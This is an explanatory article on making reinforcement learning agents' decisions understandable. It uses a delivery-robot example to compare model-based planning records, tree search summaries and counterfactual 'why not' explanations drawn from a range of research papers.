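# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through planning: model-based and model-free agents compared

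## What are model-based and model-free agents, and what needs explaining?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, it receives a number as its reward, and it adjusts its behavior. Nobody tells it which action was right. Programs that play board games and video games have learned this way, and so have some robots.

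A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and uses these predictions to choose actions or to train the rule it acts by. A model-free agent learns only what to do, or how good each action is. Engineers mostly care about the difference because it affects how much data and computation an agent needs, but it also affects how we can explain what an agent does. If a model-based agent turns left, we can, at least in principle, look up what it predicted it would find there, whereas a model-free agent may not have made any such prediction.

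For example, a delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel, and two corridors lead to the delivery point. The robot earns 10 when it delivers and loses 1 for every step it takes. The short corridor takes 3 steps if it is open and 9 if it is blocked. The long corridor always takes 5. According to the robot's model, the short corridor is open 90% of the time. The robot enters the short corridor, and a person watching wants to know why.

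### States, rewards and values

Such problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) define at the start of their survey, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the junction with the parcel. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. The environment responds with a next state, s′, and a reward, R(s, a, s′). The next state may depend partly on chance, so a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events, which is called the Markov property. The agent's policy, π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

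The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 1, the robot's returns are simple sums. The short corridor gives a return of 10 − 3 = 7 if it is open and 10 − 9 = 1 if it is blocked, while the long corridor gives 10 − 5 = 5.

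A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of following the policy from there, averaged over the states the agent might reach, so each value depends on the values one step later.

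We assume that the robot's first step into the short corridor, which has a reward of −1, shows whether the way is clear. With probability 0.9 it is, and the robot has two more steps and a delivery ahead, worth 8 in total. Otherwise, it has eight more steps and a delivery ahead, worth 2 in total. The Q-value of the short corridor is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.4, against 5 for the long one, so a policy that picks the higher value chooses the short corridor. On any one trip through it, the robot receives either 7 or 1, and the Q-value is the average over many such trips.

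### Learning a model by counting

The functions T and R belong to the environment, and the agent usually doesn't know them. An environment model, also called a world model, is the agent's learned substitute. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state and the reward. The simplest version is a table that the agent fills in by counting, and Moerland and colleagues give the formula:

estimated T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) ÷ Σ over all next states of n(s, a, next state)

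Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s and landed in s′. If the robot has entered the short corridor 20 times and found it open 18 times, the estimated chance that it is open is 18/20, or 90%. Rewards are easier to learn because the model has to predict only one extra number.

Tables quickly become impractical because the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. A robot that sees through a camera could never fill one, so designers train a neural network to make the predictions instead. The network can generalise to situations the robot has not met, but a person can no longer look up an entry such as "open, 18 times".

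For Moerland and colleagues, a model gives the agent what they call reversible access to the environment's dynamics. The agent can query any state and action, in any order, and go back to the same state to try something else. In the real building, a robot that has walked into the short corridor must carry on from there. Reversible access is a large part of the model's appeal for explanation, because a person can find out what the robot predicts for the corridor it did not take without sending it there.

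### Acting with and without a model

A model-free agent skips all this and learns the values, or a policy, directly from experience. Q-learning is the standard example. It involves one stored number for each state and action, and a small correction to that number after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

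The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction, r is the reward just received, and the "max" term is the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the robot's stored value for the short corridor is 6. It steps in, receives a reward of −1 and finds the corridor open, a state whose best stored value is 8. The new estimate is −1 + 8 = 7, so with α = 0.1 the stored value rises from 6 to 6.1. If the corridor had been blocked, a state whose best stored value is 2, the estimate would have been −1 + 2 = 1, and the stored value would have dropped to 5.5. Over many trips, the stored value ends up fluctuating around 6.4.

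So a model-free robot can arrive at the same value as a model-based one and make the same choice. At the junction, it compares 6.4 with 5. The 90% contributed to the 6.4, but nobody can recover it from that number, because a corridor that took 2 steps on four trips out of five and 10 steps on the fifth would have produced exactly the same value. The robot's table also has an entry for the state "blocked corridor", but nothing in the table links the junction to that entry.

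A model-based agent can use its model at two quite different moments.

In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model just before it acts. At the junction, the robot simulates both corridors, calculates their values as 6.4 and 5, and takes the short one. It usually discards the calculation, then starts again at the next state. A planned trajectory is one simulated run, meaning a sequence of actions together with the states and rewards that the model predicts for them. Planning this way takes time at every move, which is acceptable for a chess program but often too slow for a robot that is about to fall over.

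In background planning, the agent uses the model during training to generate imaginary trips and learns from them as if they were real, for instance by applying the Q-learning rule to simulated steps. Dyna, an algorithm Richard Sutton published in 1991, works like this. When the trained robot reaches the junction, it looks up 6.4 and 5, much as the model-free robot does. It is debatable whether the imaginary trips from training still count as its reasons at that point. Some agents plan both during training and when choosing an action. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead before each move and also trains its network on the results of its searches.

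Authors disagree on which of these agents to call "model-based". Moerland and colleagues require that the agent use a model, known or learned, and that it learn a policy or value function covering the whole state space. AlphaZero therefore counts, although it was given the rules of the game instead of learning a model. An agent that learns a model and plans over it from its current state, but stores no general policy, does not count; they classify this as "planning over a learned model". Saulières uses the term more loosely, for methods that use the environment's dynamics to obtain a policy.

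Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the designers of a model-based agent know where its world model is, because they either supply it or build a specific module to learn it. Model-free agents have no explicit world model, although Li and colleagues mention reports of navigation agents whose networks seem to form a kind of map during training. The distinction is also less clear because many model-free agents store past transitions to train on them again, and Moerland and colleagues regard such a store as closely related to the counting table.

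Agents with a learned model matter most for explanation, whether or not they also store a general policy, because their models can be wrong. A robot that has learned about a corridor from 20 trips can easily be wrong about it, and any explanation based on its predictions will then repeat the mistake. An agent given the rules of chess cannot make this kind of mistake about where a bishop may go.

### What an observer may want explained

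Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but this definition doesn't specify which question. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, sorts the papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one particular sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. Even about the robot at its junction, people can ask several questions that need different answers.

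The simplest question is why the robot took the short corridor just now. An answer would describe what the robot expected to happen there and how valuable that outcome would be.

Often, though, the person has an alternative in mind and wants to know why the robot did not take the long corridor. Miller argues that people normally ask for explanations this way, even when they don't state the alternative. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. An answer to such a question, called a contrastive explanation, has to cite a difference between the two. "Because a delivery earns 10" is true but doesn't explain the choice, since both corridors end in a delivery.

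Exploratory moves also need explaining, because they can look like mistakes. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor although its values favour the short one. Learning agents have to make such choices now and then, because an agent that always picks the action with the best current estimate may never discover that the estimate is wrong. Under the crudest scheme, ε-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random with some small probability ε, so the only explanation for the long corridor may be that the agent chose it at random. Other agents seek out states that they have rarely visited or that their model predicts badly. Their choices have a better explanation, but it concerns what the agent stood to learn and has little to do with the delivery.

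A hospital manager deciding whether to let the robot onto a ward wants to know what it does at every junction, with crates in the way and people around. What it did on one particular day matters less to her. Researchers call an explanation of the whole policy global and an explanation of a single action local. A planned trajectory starts from one particular state, so it lends itself to local explanation. To explain the whole policy with plans, someone has to collect many of them and find the pattern.

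### Faithful explanations and accurate predictions

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false. Miller, following earlier work by Biran and Cotton, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows why the decision was good, but need not describe how it was made. He also grants that when a designer wants people to trust a system, a convincing explanation may sometimes achieve this better than the true cause. But someone who asks why a system made a decision presumably wants the true cause.

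A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the agent's choice. If a screen on the robot's lid had read "Taking the long corridor: always 5 steps, never blocked" on Tuesday, when a random draw sent it down that corridor, most people would have accepted the explanation. It is plausible, since the facts about the corridor are correct, but it is unfaithful because the robot did not use the risk of a blockage to make that choice.

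Accuracy is a separate matter. A prediction is accurate if it matches what happens in the environment, and a faithful explanation may contain predictions that don't. Say builders moved in last week, and the short corridor is now open only half the time. A trip down it is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 on average, which is less than the 5 from the long corridor. The robot hasn't caught up. It plans with its old 90%, goes short, and reports that it expected 6.4 against 5. The report is entirely faithful, since those numbers did produce the choice, and the prediction behind it is badly off. For whoever maintains the robot this is a good explanation to have, because it shows where the fault lies. (One blocked trip would not be enough to show it. A 90% chance of an open corridor leaves room for one bad trip in ten.)

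### The claim about planning

In their chapter on the benefits of model-based reinforcement learning, Moerland and colleagues suggest that this approach may be an important element of explainability, because an agent with a model can report both its goals and "the way it intends to achieve them". They give the subject one short paragraph, compared with eight pages on exploration. The paragraph cites earlier work that built explanations from planned traces, but it reports no experiment in which people understood a model-based agent better than a model-free one, so their reason still needs testing.

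For the robot, the goal is the reward of 10 for a delivery, and the way is three steps down a corridor that is probably open. Communicating the goal hardly requires a model, since whoever built a model-free robot also knows that it trained on a reward for deliveries. Researchers have also found other ways to explain model-free agents. A model adds the route, with the states and rewards that the robot predicts along it. But the robot intends a predicted route only if the prediction helped determine its choice. This is fairly clear when the robot plans at the junction, but much less clear when it planned only during training.

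## What does a planned trajectory show?

An agent that plans just before it acts usually discards its calculations, but an engineer can save them as a record of the futures the agent compared. The contents of the record depend on the planning method. Two common methods are model-predictive control, which compares whole sequences of actions, and tree search, which branches out one action at a time. Records from either method are easiest to follow when a person can read the states, as with positions on a map or the robot's "blocked corridor".

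### Comparing whole sequences of actions

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, used model-predictive control to make simulated robots walk and swim. At every step, their agent goes through the same routine:

1. It generates K random sequences of actions, each H actions long. H is the planning horizon.
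2. For each sequence, it feeds its current state and the first action into the environment model, which predicts the next state. It then feeds in that predicted state and the second action, and so on up to the horizon.
3. It calculates the reward for every predicted step and adds the rewards up.
4. It executes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, observes the state it has actually reached, and starts again.

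Because of the last step, the agent commits only to the first action. The rest of the chosen sequence is a forecast that it may abandon one step later. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls the real sequence of events a trajectory and the simulated one a rollout. Someone who takes the plan as a commitment will be puzzled when the robot's second action differs from it.

An engineer can save the predicted states, the reward for each step and all the action sequences the agent rejected. In the hardest task that Nagabandi and colleagues tried, the state had 49 dimensions, so a person would probably need an animation to make sense of it. A figure in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) is much easier to read. It comes from a driving agent that compares plans such as turning left for 10 steps and then going straight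 for 5. The figure shows the predicted end of each plan, but not the predictions for the steps before it. Each plan is labelled with its steering, gas and brake settings, and the chosen one is highlighted in red. The agent carried out the first 4 of the chosen plan's 15 actions before it planned again.

Nagabandi and colleagues' model predicts a single next state, so each sequence of actions leads to one future. A single future can't represent a corridor that is open 90% of the time. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks that each output a probability distribution over next states. Their planner makes many copies of the current state, called particles. At every step, it moves each particle to a next state drawn at random from one network's prediction. It then scores the sequence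 of actions by its average reward over the particles. If the delivery robot's planner simulated the short corridor with 20 particles, about 18 would get through and 2 would be blocked, and a display could show both groups.

All the particles follow the same sequence of actions, though. Such a plan cannot contain a detour that the robot would take only if it met a blockage, and the robot has to work that out when it plans again. (We can ignore this for the delivery robot if "keep going towards the delivery point" counts as the same action on the direct route and on the detour.)

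The losing sequences may also be less informative than they look. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) points out that randomly sampled actions often don't produce meaningful behaviour. Many planners therefore sample in several rounds, drawing new sequences close to the ones that scored well before. The losing sequences are mostly aimless in the first round and mostly slight variations on the winning one by the last. A person who wonders about the other corridor may find no good plan for it in either round.

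### Itemised rewards and a lump sum

The routine above adds up rewards only as far as the horizon, but what happens afterwards often matters. With a horizon of two steps, the delivery robot would predict rewards of −1 and −1 in either corridor. It would score both at −2 and have no reason to prefer one. Many planners therefore add a terminal value, which is an estimate of all the reward still to come after the horizon:

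score = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) × r_(H−1) + γ^H × V(s_H)

Here r₀ to r_(H−1) are the predicted rewards for the next H steps, s_H is the predicted state at the horizon, and V(s_H) is its terminal value. If the outcome is uncertain, the planner averages the score over the futures it predicts.

We can list every term before the last one step by step, with each reward next to the state that produced it. A good display would include the discounts, because they can be large. The agent in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) plans 100 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, so a reward at the hundredth step counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

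The last term is a single number. Ideally, according to *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), it would come from the optimal value function, which gives the total that the best possible behaviour would produce from that state onwards. This function is hard to compute, so designers usually approximate it, often with algorithms closely related to reinforcement learning, as *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), for example, a neural network provides the approximation. The result is like a Q-value, but for a state rather than a state and an action. Nobody can tell from this number which later events the agent expects, so a model-based agent's plan can end in a number as opaque as anything in a model-free agent.

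Suppose the delivery robot plans two steps ahead and its terminal values happen to be right, with γ = 1:

| Predicted future | Probability | Rewards for the first two steps | Terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, open | 90% | −1, −1 | 9 | 7 |
| Short corridor, blocked | 10% | −1, −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Long corridor | 100% | −1, −1 | 7 | 5 |

The short corridor scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, against 5 for the long one. But the itemised rewards are the same in every row, so the whole difference between the corridors comes from the terminal values. The predicted states help a little, since a person who sees "blocked corridor" next to the 3 can guess that the robot still has a long way to go, but the plan doesn't contain the rest of the journey. With a horizon of nine steps, the plan would show the whole blocked route as nine rewards of −1 and a delivery reward of 10, and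 the robot would need no terminal value.

Some planners don't use a learned estimate of the value beyond the horizon. Nagabandi and colleagues add up rewards only up to the horizon, and *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses the same kind of planner because that planner's only learned component is the dynamics model. We can then itemise a plan's score completely, but the agent ignores everything beyond the horizon. A longer horizon would let us itemise more of the future, but it takes more computation and gives the model's errors more steps in which to build up.

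Even a plan with a terminal value contains more information than the 6.4 and 5 that a model-free robot stores. The same 6.4 can arise in a building where the short corridor is always open but a delivery through it earns a reward of 9.4 instead of 10, so that every trip returns 9.4 − 3 = 6.4. A blockage there would mean that something had changed, while the original robot should expect one on about every tenth trip. The planner's record distinguishes the two buildings because it lists returns of 7 at 90% and 1 at 10% for the original, and 6.4 at 100% for the other.

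Such a record is easy to turn into sentences if the states have names. Saulières describes a 2016 approach by Wang and colleagues that fills templates with the expected reward and the probabilities of different outcomes. For the delivery robot, one sentence might be "There is a 90% chance that the short corridor is open."

### Branching one action at a time

Tree search starts from the current state, the root of the tree, and adds a branch for each possible action. The model predicts which states each action could lead to, and the planner branches again from those. When the planner stops branching, it scores the states at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and passes the values back towards the root. It keeps the value of the best action wherever the agent has a choice, and takes the average wherever the outcome is random.

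If the delivery robot searches only one step deep, its tree has three leaves: an open corridor worth 8, a blocked corridor worth 2, and a position one step along the long corridor worth 6. Passing these values back to the junction repeats the Q-value calculation and gives the same results, 6.4 and 5. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a deeper tree could also contain a different continuation for each outcome, such as turning back if the corridor is blocked.

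*Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) uses an example small enough for a person to read on a map. On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent collects fuel pods and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it. The model outputs probabilities for where the agent and the adversary will be after each move. The planner uses model-predictive control, with candidate trajectories generated by a tree. It tries all four directions from every state it reaches, ranks the resulting trajectories by reward, executes the first action of the best one and plans again.

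Trying every action sequence becomes impossible as the number of steps grows. With four actions available at each step, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences over ten steps, which is more than a million. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, explores only part of the tree of possible sequences. It works in rounds, and *McXai* (2022) divides each round into four phases. In selection, the planner follows existing branches down to a leaf. In expansion, it adds one or more new states below that leaf. In the rollout, it plays random moves from a new state until the game ends. In backpropagation, it uses the result to update every state on the way back to the root.

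During selection, the planner has to balance branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. A common rule, from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, picks the action with the highest value of

average result so far + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the planner has tried this action there, and c sets how much it explores. An action with poor results soon gets few visits. If the delivery robot runs 100 simulations, it might spend 80 on the short corridor and find it open in 71 of them. If every simulation ends in a delivery, the short corridor then scores (71 × 7 + 9 × 1) ÷ 80, or about 6.3. The tree contains only a sample of the model's predictions, so a display taken from it would put the chance of an open corridor at 89% instead of 90%.

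In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) save the available actions, visit counts, estimated values and subsequent outcomes for every state in the tree. The record includes the rejected branches and how often the planner visited each one. At the leaves, however, the search receives only a value. If that value comes from random rollouts, the simulated games can be replayed, although their random moves don't show what the agent expects to happen. If a neural network scores the leaves, as in AlphaZero, there are no simulated games to replay.

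A leaf where the game is over needs no estimate. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns search trees into text for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In the board game Breakthrough, one move averaged only 0.46 in simulations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, but the search had proved that it wins in two turns. The program gave this proven win as the explanation, which shows the reader much more than the average does.

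Another of their examples, from the board game Gomoku, shows that an explanation can't assume the planner chose the move with the highest estimated value. The planner had 221 possible moves and chose one with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates, including one of 100%. It had visited the chosen move 1,111 times in a search of 4,671 rounds, which left an average of about 16 visits for each of the others. Some of the high estimates probably came from a few lucky simulations. According to the generated explanation, the choice was decided by a second statistic, which measures how well each move had done in simulations that included it at any point, not just as the next move. Anyone who displays a search tree therefore also has to state the rule by which the planner picks its move.

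### Too many branches to show

These records are usually far too large for anyone to read. The agent that plans 100 steps ahead compares 128 sequences each time, so it predicts 12,800 states. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) describes search trees with thousands of simulated futures. Even a single plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps, and *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) notes that communicating such a plan is not trivial either.

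One remedy is to show only the best line, which game programmers call the principal variation, but this can leave out outcomes that affected the agent's choice. In the delivery robot's best line, the short corridor is open and the robot delivers after three steps, for a return of 7. The robot based its choice on 6.4 because it also considered that the corridor might be blocked, which the display leaves out.

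Showing only the most likely future for each choice can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Suppose the robot's model gave the short corridor only a 60% chance of being open. The short corridor would then score 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, and the robot would take the long one, which scores 5. The display would show 7 for the short corridor and 5 for the long one, so the robot would seem to have picked the worse one. It would leave out the 40% chance that the short corridor is closed, which is the reason the robot avoided it.

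Baier and Kaisers show the best line with its most important alternatives at each move, and let the user explore the rest of the tree. They also summarise whole branches by how many simulations reached a recognisable event, such as the capture of a particular piece. An, Baier and colleagues (2024) do something similar for a transit company's dispatchers in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*. One of their explanations summarises about 150 simulated scenarios after a vehicle has accepted a passenger. In about 10% of them the passenger arrives late, typically by around 23 minutes, mainly because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. This is more useful to a dispatcher than an average reward, and it includes the unlikely outcomes that the best line leaves out.

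In both systems, someone has to decide beforehand which events to count. A summary of captured pieces won't help a player who wants to know about something else. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) proposes a more automatic method that uses information theory to simplify the tree itself. Lu and colleagues instead gave a language model the saved statistics and let users ask questions in their own words. They tested this on FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and 15 of the 21 answers contained all the key information they checked for. One answer gave the correct figures for the agent's move left, which it attributed to left having the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. But it put the risk of moving down at 34.1% in one sentence and 78.4% a few lines later, and it left out the fourth direction. Even when the search tree is an exact record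 of the planning, a program can introduce errors when it turns that record into prose.

A summary can't include futures that the planner never simulated. In the Gomoku search, one rejected move had an average of −0.6, but this is weak evidence against the move because it rests on only five simulations. One win and four losses would produce it.

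## How does a model answer "why not the other action?"

A planner may have recorded little about the action a person asks about, but the environment model can still simulate it afterwards. To answer "Why not the long corridor?", we run the model twice from the junction. One rollout starts with the action the robot took, and the other starts with the foil, which is taking the long corridor. The answer is the difference between their predicted consequences.

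### Two rollouts from the same junction

The long corridor always returns 5, so the comparison depends only on whether the short corridor is open:

| Short corridor | Probability | Return if the robot goes short | Return if it goes long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Blocked | 10% | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The average difference is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, which is the gap between 6.4 and 5. The two parts are more informative than the total because they show that the short corridor saves two steps on nine trips out of ten and adds four on the tenth.

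The robot would have preferred the long corridor if it had put the chance that the short one was open below two-thirds. If p is that chance, the short corridor's advantage is 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The robot's estimate of 90% came from finding the short corridor open on 18 of 20 trips. It would still have chosen that corridor if the count had been 14, but not if it had been 13. An engineer who knows the two-thirds threshold needn't worry about whether the true figure is 85% or 95%.

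If the robot compared both corridors when it planned, these numbers come from its planning record. If it never simulated the long corridor, the second rollout is a new calculation. It shows what the robot's model predicts for that corridor, but this prediction played no part in the choice.

The person also has to decide what the agent does after the first foil action. Amitai, Septon and Amir force a single action and then let the agent follow its own policy in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023). Their program COViz shows the two futures side by side for a car on a simulated highway. It uses a simulator instead of a learned model, but the comparison works the same way. They chose rollouts of seven steps because very short ones don't reveal a difference and long ones increasingly reflect later decisions. They acknowledge that the display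 doesn't explicitly answer the "why" question, since viewers have to infer the agent's preferences.

Letting the agent follow its own policy can also produce a future the person didn't have in mind. Suppose the long corridor took 7 steps instead of 5. After one step, carrying on would be worth 10 − 6 = 4, while going back to the junction would be worth −1 + 6.4 = 5.4. The robot would turn round, so the rollout wouldn't show the whole long route to someone who wanted to know about it.

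COViz normally takes the agent's second-best action as the foil. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this choice as heuristic and notes that the method works only with discrete actions, which rules out something like a steering angle. The second-best action is obviously the one the person means when there are only two corridors, but it might not be when there are twenty.

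*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) lets the person propose a whole sequence of actions. The agent has to fetch a key, go through a door and reach a goal. A program first looks for states on the agent's best route that are hard to avoid. From each state, it simulates a few random actions, lets the policy take over, and counts how often the agent returns to that state on its way to the goal. This identified getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal as subgoals. The program then runs the person's sequence through the agent's learned model and reports the first subgoal that the sequence misses. When the person was wrong about where the door was, the program reported passing through the door as the missed subgoal. The method assumes that the model is accurate and that the proposed sequence fails,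 so it can't explain why the agent avoids the long corridor, which also leads to the goal but takes longer.

### Consequences in the user's terms

The delivery robot's states have convenient names, but many agents work with coordinates and sensor readings. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right. Walking through forest adds a small penalty, and a trap or a monster ends the trip. Someone asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps.

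First, it turns the question into a foil policy by adding two sets of Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the values the agent has learned, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions the person asked about. The bonus is designed to make the foil policy choose those actions near the starting state, but it is weighted by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from that state and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight is 37% at a distance of σ and close to zero at 3σ, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's own policy as the distance grows.

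Second, a transition model simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps. If the model is probabilistic, the method can take the most probable next state at each step.

Third, the method translates each predicted state and action into terms that a person chose beforehand. Classifiers, small programs trained to answer yes or no, detect situations such as "next to a trap" and outcomes such as "in the forest". The designers mark each outcome as good or bad.

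Fourth, it subtracts the foil's list from the list for the agent's own policy, which leaves everything the agent expects only under its own policy. A fuller version also lists what the agent expects only under the foil. The method then puts the results into a sentence template that names the agent's most common action, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes.

Van der Waa and colleagues prefer giving the agent a bonus for following the route in the question, rather than forcing it to do so. The agent may still deviate from that route where this brings more reward in the long run, so the simulation stays closer to how the agent would really behave. As in COViz, the drawback is that the person may get the agent's version of the foil instead of the route they asked about.

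The subtraction can also remove the reason for the choice. In the corridor example, one list would contain "short corridor" and "delivered", and the other "long corridor" and "delivered". Only "short corridor" would be left, which doesn't explain the choice to the person. The real difference is that the routes take three and five steps, but this appears only if a designer thought to include an outcome such as "arrives within four steps". The possible blockage is also missing if the method follows only the most probable future. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could instead keep the probabilities of all the states, which would include the blockage but make the explanation longer.

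In a pilot survey, the researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one helped more, but they didn't test whether the format improved understanding. Participants tended to favour explanations of the whole policy over explanations of one action, and ample information over brevity. The researchers caution that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Contrast may also not always help. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* that complete descriptions of a policy worked at least as well as descriptions of how it differed from a familiar one.

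### Chains from an action to a reward

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, build an environment model that tracks how an action produces its consequences, which a list of consequences doesn't show. They split the state into named variables and use statistical tests to find which variables affect which. For each possible link, the test checks whether one variable still helps to predict another once all the other current variables are known. A separate network then predicts each variable from its causes only, and also learns how strongly each cause matters under a given action.

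To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely future for several steps. It draws an arrow wherever one variable noticeably affects another at the next step, then searches for every path from the current state to a reward. Yu and colleagues call the result a causal chain.

One of their examples comes from a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent earns 1 point for every marine it produces. Marines come from barracks, and the agent can build barracks only if it has a supply depot. When the agent builds supply depots, which earn no points themselves, the chain looks like this:

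- The number of depots rises from 7 to 11, and money falls from 505 to 330.
- The number of barracks rises from 1 to 3, then to 6.
- The number of marines rises from 0 to 6, which earns 6 points.

For a "why not" question, the program would build a second chain for the alternative action (the foil) and keep only the variables that differ between the two chains. Yu and colleagues define this comparison in an appendix, but their worked examples all explain a single action without comparing it to another. The definition uses shortened chains, which include only the starting variables, the rewards and the variables directly before the rewards. In the StarCraft example, the shortened chain goes straight from building depots to having six marines. It omits the barracks, so a player who doesn't see what depots have to do with marines would need the full chain.

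For the delivery robot, a causal chain could include the number of steps as a variable. The comparison would then show the difference between 3 and 5 steps, which van der Waa's lists would omit. But because the program simulates only the most likely future, the comparison would still leave out the blockage.

Yu and colleagues tested whether their method finds the right links in a simple environment they designed to contain misleading correlations. It recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% when they analysed the data for each action separately and 90.0% when they skipped the statistical tests. The chain can still be incomplete in a game. In the StarCraft task, their model had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the minerals that bring in money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little of what happens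 when it builds more workers.

Suppose a player asks why the agent didn't build more workers. If the model is missing the link between workers and income, the foil rollout, which simulates the alternative action, will predict no extra income from them. That prediction is wrong, but the explanation is still faithful if the agent neglected workers for this reason. The missing link matters a great deal for "why not" questions because people ask them about actions the agent rarely takes, which are the ones it has the least experience with.

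Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs someone to define the variables in advance. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds, which they reduced to six by hand. The method doesn't work for an agent that sees only camera images unless another program extracts the variables first.

### What would have had to be different

Besides comparing futures, we can ask what would have had to be different for the agent to take the foil action. The two-thirds threshold is one answer, but a nurse in the corridor can't change a number inside the robot's model. She might find it more useful to know that the robot would have gone the long way if there had been a barrier in front of the short corridor.

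*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate images of such situations. The method builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns an environment model from images and uses it to train its policy. The model represents each situation as a latent state, a vector of learned numbers that a decoder network can turn back into an image. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. They train it on the agent's stored experience, with the rewards removed and the sequences reversed.

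Their explanation takes three steps:

1. The person names the action the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model takes this predicted state and the action, generates a state that could have come before, and displays it as an image.

The image is supposed to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the action that the person wanted.

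Singh and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 70 people, randomly assigning 37 to see the explanations and 33 to a control group. The agents made coffee in a small grid world based on Minecraft, using odd recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. After training the agents, the researchers tampered with the world in four ways, and each time the agent failed to complete its recipe. Everyone watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, one from when the agent left the best route and three from random moments. The explanation group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot. Participants then had to say what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

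| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

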